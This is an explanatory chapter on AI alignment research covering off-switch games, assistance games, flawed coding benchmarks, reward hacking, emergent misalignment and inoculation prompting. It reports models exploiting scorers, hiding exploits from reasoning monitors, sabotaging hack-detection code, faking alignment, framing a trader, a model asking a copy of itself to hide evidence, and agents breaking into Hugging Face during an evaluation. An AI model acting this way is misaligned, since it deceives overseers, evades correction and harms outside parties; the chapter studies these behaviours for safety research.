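### When the robot lets a person switch it off

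The best-known application of assistance games is to shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot has a plan whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan at once without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

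Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. A rational person would allow the plan only if it was good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. More generally, waiting for a rational person's decision is worth the average of the plan's value U with every negative value replaced by 0. This can't be less than the average of U, or less than 0, so the robot never has a reason to disable its switch. If it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait.

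The result depends on the person making good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the robot's choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Acting at once beats waiting exactly when

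P(U ≥ 0) · P(person wrong | U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] > P(U < 0) · P(person right | U < 0) · |E[U | U < 0]|.

The left side is the value lost when the person stops good plans, and the right side is the harm avoided when they stop bad ones. In the example, if the person errs with probability e regardless of the plan's value, the robot bypasses them when 8e > 4(1 − e), which simplifies to e > 1/3.

The type of error the person makes matters as well as the rate. If the person never stops a good plan, the left side is zero and waiting is at least as good as acting, however many bad plans they let through. If the robot is certain that its plan is good, the right side is zero, so it acts without waiting if there is any chance of a mistaken shutdown.

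Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain, but this would also make it less useful. In a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the person wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence warrants. Its usefulness falls more steeply with extra uncertainty when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot could find out about U in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

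### When the robot's reward function or prior is wrong

The deference result assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct given its evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes those beliefs wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

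A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because it expects the action to yield either 2 or 54. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1, the person actually gets −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions the person gives.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The robot treats a shutdown order as evidence about θ, but it prefers to continue for either value of θ. The person can correct the robot's belief about θ but not the formula that uses θ, which is where the mistake is.

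Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The person can tell every robot to take the safe action, then switch off any that starts on the risky one. This yields a reward of 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the switch isn't available, it does so, and the average is negative again.

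Rewarding the robot for shutting down also causes problems. If the reward is large, even robots that work properly shut down, and the person gets nothing from them. If the reward only equals what the robot would have expected from continuing, a small loss from avoiding the switch is enough to make it accept shutdown, and a small gain is enough to make it avoid the switch.

Carey argues that an error in the prior could have the same effect as the sign error, and that designers most need a shutdown mechanism when they have made such a mistake. He recommends a small module that enforces shutdown even if the rest of the system is wrong. The module should be simple enough to verify, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design could fit into an assistance game but doesn't provide one.

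The sign error is large, changing the value of the risky action by 104 when θ is 1. Small errors are less likely to stop a robot from deferring. In the example with the plan worth 10 or −20, waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so a robot whose estimate of each option's value is off by less than 2 still waits. When the robot is nearly certain that its plan is good, the margin is much narrower, and a small error can lead it to act without waiting.

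### When each player knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can have a reason to bypass the person even when the person is perfectly rational, both receive the same reward, and the robot's model contains no errors.

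In their File Deletion Game, a robot has code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the shared reward for running the code. The reward for not running it is 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
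| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always asks for permission. The person can't see the type of code, so on version 1.0 they expect a reward of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it and refuse. On version 2.0 they expect (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agree. Half of all computers have version 2.0, so the average reward is 1.

Under the best joint policy, the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and nothing on version 1.0, where the person refuses, so its average is 2.5. The overall average is 7/4.

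The robot gains by not asking about legacy code because a rational person would get both decisions wrong, refusing working code on version 1.0 and approving broken code on version 2.0. The person makes the best choice given what they know, but their ignorance affects the robot as irrationality does in the formula of Wängberg and colleagues.

If the robot could tell the person which type of code it had, the person would approve only the two combinations with a positive reward. The average would rise to 2, and the robot could safely leave every decision to the person. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always defers. The same is true if the person already knows everything relevant that the robot knows. The robot never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that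 the person knows.

A variant of the game shows that, between these extremes, deference can fall as the person learns more. This variant has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the person sees only the first digit of the version number. The best policy is for the robot to always ask and for the person to agree only on version 2.0, which earns an average of 6/6 = 1. If the robot ran type A without asking, it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1, and the average would fall to 5/6.

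If the person can see the full version number and the robot still always asks, the person will also agree on version 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. The average rises to 7/6. But the loss of 2 now occurs whether or not the robot asks about type A, so the only effect of running type A without asking is a gain of 1 on version 1.0. That raises the average to 8/6, and the robot's best policy is to ask only about type B. The extra information makes both players better off and also removes the robot's reason to ask about type A.

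Other attempts to increase deference can fail in the same way. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the robot defers less after it loses information. In other games they construct, allowing the robot one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring, although full communication solves the problem.

The robot's question can also convey information. In the File Deletion Game, a person who knows the robot's policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. This works only if both share an understanding of what asking signals, and the email game suggests they shouldn't assume that they do. But the person would give the same answer without the inference, so the robot's reason to act alone in this game doesn't depend on it. If a person never draws such inferences, giving them more information can reduce the shared reward, so the robot has a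 reason to withhold some of it.

If the shared reward captures everything the person cares about, a robot that bypasses them in these games is doing what they want. Garber and colleagues doubt that the reward usually captures everything, since it may omit things people value, possibly including keeping control. Their model covers a single decision by a rational person who can answer without reducing the reward, and they leave open how often such games arise in practice.

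### When there may be no reward to know

All of these models assume that the person has a fixed reward function, even if they can't write it down. People's choices don't always fit one. Suppose someone who is offered two options at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No fixed values for the three options would produce this pattern. When offered all three, the same person picks A, B and C in the ratio 1:2:3.

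A robot that assumes the person's reward is fixed may never discover that this assumption is wrong. Suppose it believes that option A is worth nothing to the person, and that either B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, or the reverse. It also believes that offering all three options costs 1. It therefore offers only B and C, which saves the cost and includes the person's favourite under both hypotheses. The person picks B, and the robot becomes confident that B is best. It doesn't find out that the person would have picked C half the time if A had also been on offer.

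The reward could accommodate such choices by depending on which options are on offer, but then the robot might learn little from one set of options that applies to another. Preferences that change over time are easier to include because the game's state can contain them, although the robot then needs a model of how they change. It also needs to avoid changing them to make them easier to satisfy, and the definition of the game provides no standard for that. The objection is less serious for narrow tasks. Someone who asks for a program that passes a set of tests has a reasonably definite goal, while someone who wants help choosing a career may not.

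### Solving an assistance game at scale

Early experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house from blocks in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Both receive 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 point for each mistake.

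Ordinary reinforcement learning failed when the researchers used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to train an assistant alongside a simulated person. Most of the assistant's early changes were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

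Their method, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. One network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions. The table shows results with one simulated person on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

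| | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant is a best response to a fixed model of the person, so its quality depends on that model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. The two models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. After ten minutes, one had finished 99% of the house, compared with 80% for real people. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, and the most accurate of them had finished only 41%. A model that combined imitation and planning finished 75%.

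The combined models predicted individual actions slightly less accurately than the imitation models but seemed to produce the best assistants. This fits Milli and Dragan's warning that the model that best predicts people isn't always the most useful one for a robot.

The researchers then tested the assistant with real people, who built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, and when a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong blocks of the same kind.

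This is good evidence that a machine can work out a complicated goal from a person's actions and help before it is sure of that goal. The comparison with current training methods is less complete because the imitator represents only the first stage of chatbot training. The researchers didn't include RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The experiment also avoided most of the difficulties in the earlier examples. The goal was a specific house, the reward function was exactly right, and the assistant had no off switch to disable and nothing to gain from deceiving anyone.

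Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user whose task is hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant an incentive to ask clarifying questions and less incentive to deceive the user, because the judge would have access to the real task. But the judge's score would be a proxy reward, and the simulated user would be another possibly inaccurate model of people.

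## What language models trained on imperfect rewards do

In an assistance game, the machine by definition tries to maximise what the person wants. Developers instead train today's language models on proxy rewards. For coding, these usually come from automated tests of the model's changes, so it matters how often the tests are wrong and what models do when they are.

### How often coding tests are wrong

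SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code, and its fix is accepted if it passes hidden tests. In a first check, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that the company's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

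In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

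The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed. Selecting problems this way helps find tests that reject correct work, but it can easily miss tests that accept bad work.

Models sometimes passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter that its description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

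OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. The audit, published in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered 731 tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while teams of five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). The audit also found tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

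The best models were passing 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken ones. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a model can guess correctly what a vague description means. Others may be incomplete fixes, or solutions that the model didn't work out for itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

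This is only indirect evidence about training, because a benchmark measures finished models and the tests that developers use as rewards may be better or worse. Those tests may well have similar faults if they come from the same source, since programmers write them to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. Training also needs far more tasks than a benchmark, so having five or six engineers review each one would be very expensive.

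Rejecting correct answers usually does less damage in training than accepting wrong ones, but if a test rejects nearly all correct work, a model may be able to earn a reward only through an exploit. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, has nine problems whose description or tests are ambiguous. In some, the expected output is arbitrary, so a model can hardly pass without writing the expected answers into its code or changing the tests. Models hacked the ambiguous problems much more often than the others. *EvilGenie* also notes that what a model should do with such a problem is debatable.

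### How often models exploit the scorer

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. METR found that o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a larger collection of software tasks. It tentatively attributed the difference to the model being able to see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. A model's hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

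A year later, models exploited flaws in tests often enough to make measurements of their ability unreliable. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

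| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The top and bottom rows score the same behaviour with two different rewards. The bottom row uses the proxy, whether the scorer accepted the result. The top row comes closer to the intended reward, whether the model solved the task in an acceptable way. Neither measures ability well. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability, while counting it as a success gives credit for beating the scorer. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

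METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the larger figures also go well beyond what the tasks can support. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

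Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect proxy reward can be hacked, but their theorem doesn't show whether a model will learn to do so in training. Measurements show that coding models often do.

### Models that know what the user wanted

After o3 exploited the scoring in one of METR's 2025 tasks, the researchers asked it ten times whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This is some evidence against the explanation that models exploit scoring because they misunderstand the task, a problem that better instructions or better inference about the user's goals should reduce. But the answers show only that o3 could recognise the problem afterwards. It may not have considered the user's intentions before acting.

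Language models hacked some games even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. Each puzzle had a bug in its logic and a hidden solution that the model could reach. Some prompts gave only the rules, some told the model to follow them, and some explicitly forbade hacking. The prompts also varied in pressure, from simply asking the model to win to threatening to replace it if it lost. Each combination of model, puzzle and type of prompt had only ten games, so the exact rates are uncertain.

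Models can learn to exploit a reward during training even when they are told not to. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, told four models about three ways to exploit a set of coding tests and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning under most of the settings the researchers tried. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compared five prompts, from a request to hack to a ban on hacking, and found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it.

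The delay follows from the policy gradient formula. Suppose a single prompt has only two possible outputs, an honest solution that passes the tests half the time and an exploit that always passes. If the model starts out using the exploit 10% of the time, it uses it half the time by training time 13, measured as before. If a prohibition reduces the starting share to 1%, the model uses the exploit half the time by time 108. The prohibition makes the exploit rarer at first, so training reinforces it more slowly, but the model gets no extra reward for obeying. The prohibition works only if the exploit is so rare that the model never produces it during training, or if training stops early enough.

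Models may also learn to hide their exploits. In the experiments with five prompts, models whose prompts prohibited reward hacking often concealed or disguised the exploit in their written reasoning. The researchers questioned one of these models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to see whether it had forgotten what counted as a hack. It still identified the exploits as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. A developer who monitors only the reasoning could therefore miss exploits that are visible in the code.

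A KL penalty may make this worse. Golechha and colleagues found that with a stronger penalty, their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem properly and then submitted an exploit. That would be consistent with the earlier result that penalties on action probabilities often fail to prevent hacking, since a short exploit can follow many lines of ordinary reasoning. The researchers don't claim to have shown that the penalty causes the mismatch.

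These results show limits on what inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games can achieve by themselves. The problem is different for a model that can already state the person's objective but is rewarded for passing a test suite, because nothing in training makes it act on that objective.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking would be easier to manage if it occurred only in tasks that reward it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) reports an experiment on whether it spreads to other situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic first gave a model knowledge of some exploits, either in its prompt or by continuing its pretraining on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that were vulnerable to these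 exploits, and tested it in situations unrelated to passing tests.

At about the point when the model learned to hack, its behaviour got worse in the other situations too. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned. It also cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

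The researchers taught the model the exploits and chose tasks where they worked, which gave it more help than ordinary training would. The experiment therefore shows what can follow once a model hacks routinely, but not how often this happens in normal training.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models and training tasks. The models consistently hacked the reward, but they did not consistently become misaligned. The table shows some of the most affected runs. The average covers six tests of misbehaviour. In one of them, the model can frame a human trader for breaking the law so that the firm gives the model a larger role.

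| Model | Source of knowledge about exploits | Average misbehaviour | Framed the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

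The average effect can come mostly from a single test. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the trader test accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points. The comparison is also less clear for that model because a copy trained with the exploits disabled also came to misbehave slightly more. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hacked when its prompt described the exploits, but its misbehaviour barely increased.

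Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a model could pass only by exploiting the tests. In runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking in nearly every attempt by the end, and its misbehaviour scores rose at the same time. The scores did not rise in runs where it never learned to hack. This is good evidence that the rise came from the hacking rather than from training in general, but unlike these problems, real tasks usually leave an honest way to earn the reward.

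Regret bounds can't predict this spread, because framing a trader was never part of the coding tasks. Two models that pass the same tests earn the same training reward, even if only one would frame the trader. As in goal misgeneralisation, the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

A second experiment by Jose and Stastny suggests that the text a model was trained on influences how learning to hack changes its other behavior. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents claiming that reward hackers favor consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its results. When the model then learned to hack, it gave more answers of that kind. Learning to hack had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. If a model has learned from ordinary text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, training it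 to cheat could similarly make it less trustworthy in those ways.

### Giving permission during training

One possible response to reward hacking is to change how the model interprets it instead of trying to prevent it. In inoculation prompting, as Anthropic describes it, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and remove it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in these tasks. The model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour in other situations was 75% to 90% lower than without this permission.

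The scorer gives the same code the same reward whether or not the prompt contains the permission. Any distance between reward functions calculated only from the code and its score would therefore be zero between the two training runs. The permission changes the intended behaviour, because the developers are now asking for what the scorer rewards. The prompt is also part of the state, so training with the permission provides no direct evidence of what the model will do in states without it.

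The evidence from replications is mixed. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained with permission to hack misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit, and their models misbehaved most on average when the prompt asked them to hack. In reply to a reader's question, they agreed that the low rates of misbehavior and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this result.

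Permission also has to come at the right point. Jose and Stastny tried giving it in advance by training Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own exploits. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. They used one model and a fairly small amount of text, so a larger effort might work. The result is still a reason not to rely on a model's stated beliefs when predicting how it will generalise.

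Researchers disagree about why the prompt works. The original explanation was that a model with permission to hack its reward isn't disobeying anyone, so training doesn't teach it to disobey. One of the researchers behind *Inoculation prompting* (Wichers et al.) later rejected this explanation in an online discussion, arguing instead that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training on them doesn't strengthen a reward-hacking character.

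The policy-gradient formula gives a rough idea of how this could work. To raise an exploit's probability from 1% to 99%, training has to raise its score relative to the alternative by 9.2. If the prompt alone makes the model use the exploit 90% of the time, training has to add only 2.4 to reach 99%. A smaller change leaves less to spread to other situations. But the documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment also made Llama learn to hack faster, and it ended up more misaligned, so making hacking easier to learn isn't enough to prevent misalignment.

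The prompt's wording seems to matter more in some kinds of training than in others. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, points out that Anthropic succeeded with general permission in reinforcement learning, while supervised training on existing examples required prompts that described the exact misbehaviour. He suggests the difference depends on whether the model produces its own training answers. If general permission is enough when it does, that would help developers, who usually can't predict which exploits a model will find.

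Another explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have this effect, and that it also suppresses traits the developers want to keep. When they varied the wording of the permission during training, the wanted traits returned, but so did more of the unwanted ones. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt with the training prompt and almost never without it.

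Two other results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the prompt, the model answered in English but kept the capitals. If it had tied everything it learned to the prompt, it would have dropped both habits. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared prompts that asked for the bad trait with placebo prompts that didn't. Prompts that strongly requested the trait reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, more than the placebos did, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing.

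The permission probably reduces the spread of misbehaviour, but some of the apparent improvement comes from testing the model with prompts that differ from the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that prompts resembling the training prompt can still bring misalignment back, though less so when the model learned from its own answers. Developers therefore need to test an inoculated model with prompts like the ones it trained on. This matters for coding agents because users often tell them to do whatever it takes to make the tests pass.

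*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to avoid such accidental triggers with a special label that users can't reproduce in ordinary text. On a set of programming problems, Qwen and Olmo models trained this way wrote the expected answers into their code far less often than models trained with a standard permission prompt. But typed descriptions of the exploit still triggered it in Qwen. No method worked on a Gemma model, which already hacked almost every time a prompt asked it to.

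Training a model to stop a bad behavior also doesn't teach it the correct one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Inoculation rarely led them to give the correct answer. Similarly, a model that stops exploiting tests may still be unable to solve the problem.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling each training answer with how strictly it was evaluated, then asking the trained model for behaviour that would pass a stricter evaluation. Unlike giving the model permission to exploit the flawed reward, this keeps a connection between that reward and the intended one. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

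### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. METR's conclusion is an interpretation of the agents' records, and one incident can't show how often such behaviour occurs. But the incident suggests that an agent's interest in its scorer can have consequences far outside the task.

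Theorems about proxy rewards describe part of this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how optimisation can sacrifice whatever a proxy omits, and scores tend to omit things like the security of an outside company. But their model, like the other theorems, assumes that someone has listed the possible states and actions in advance. If an evaluation's designers believe that their agents can't reach the outside world, they will leave it out of both the environment and the reward. A bound on regret within that environment then doesn't limit the damage outside it.

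Before the break-in, METR noted in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect something worse. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. To tell whether such a model had really improved, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in an ordinary test before release.
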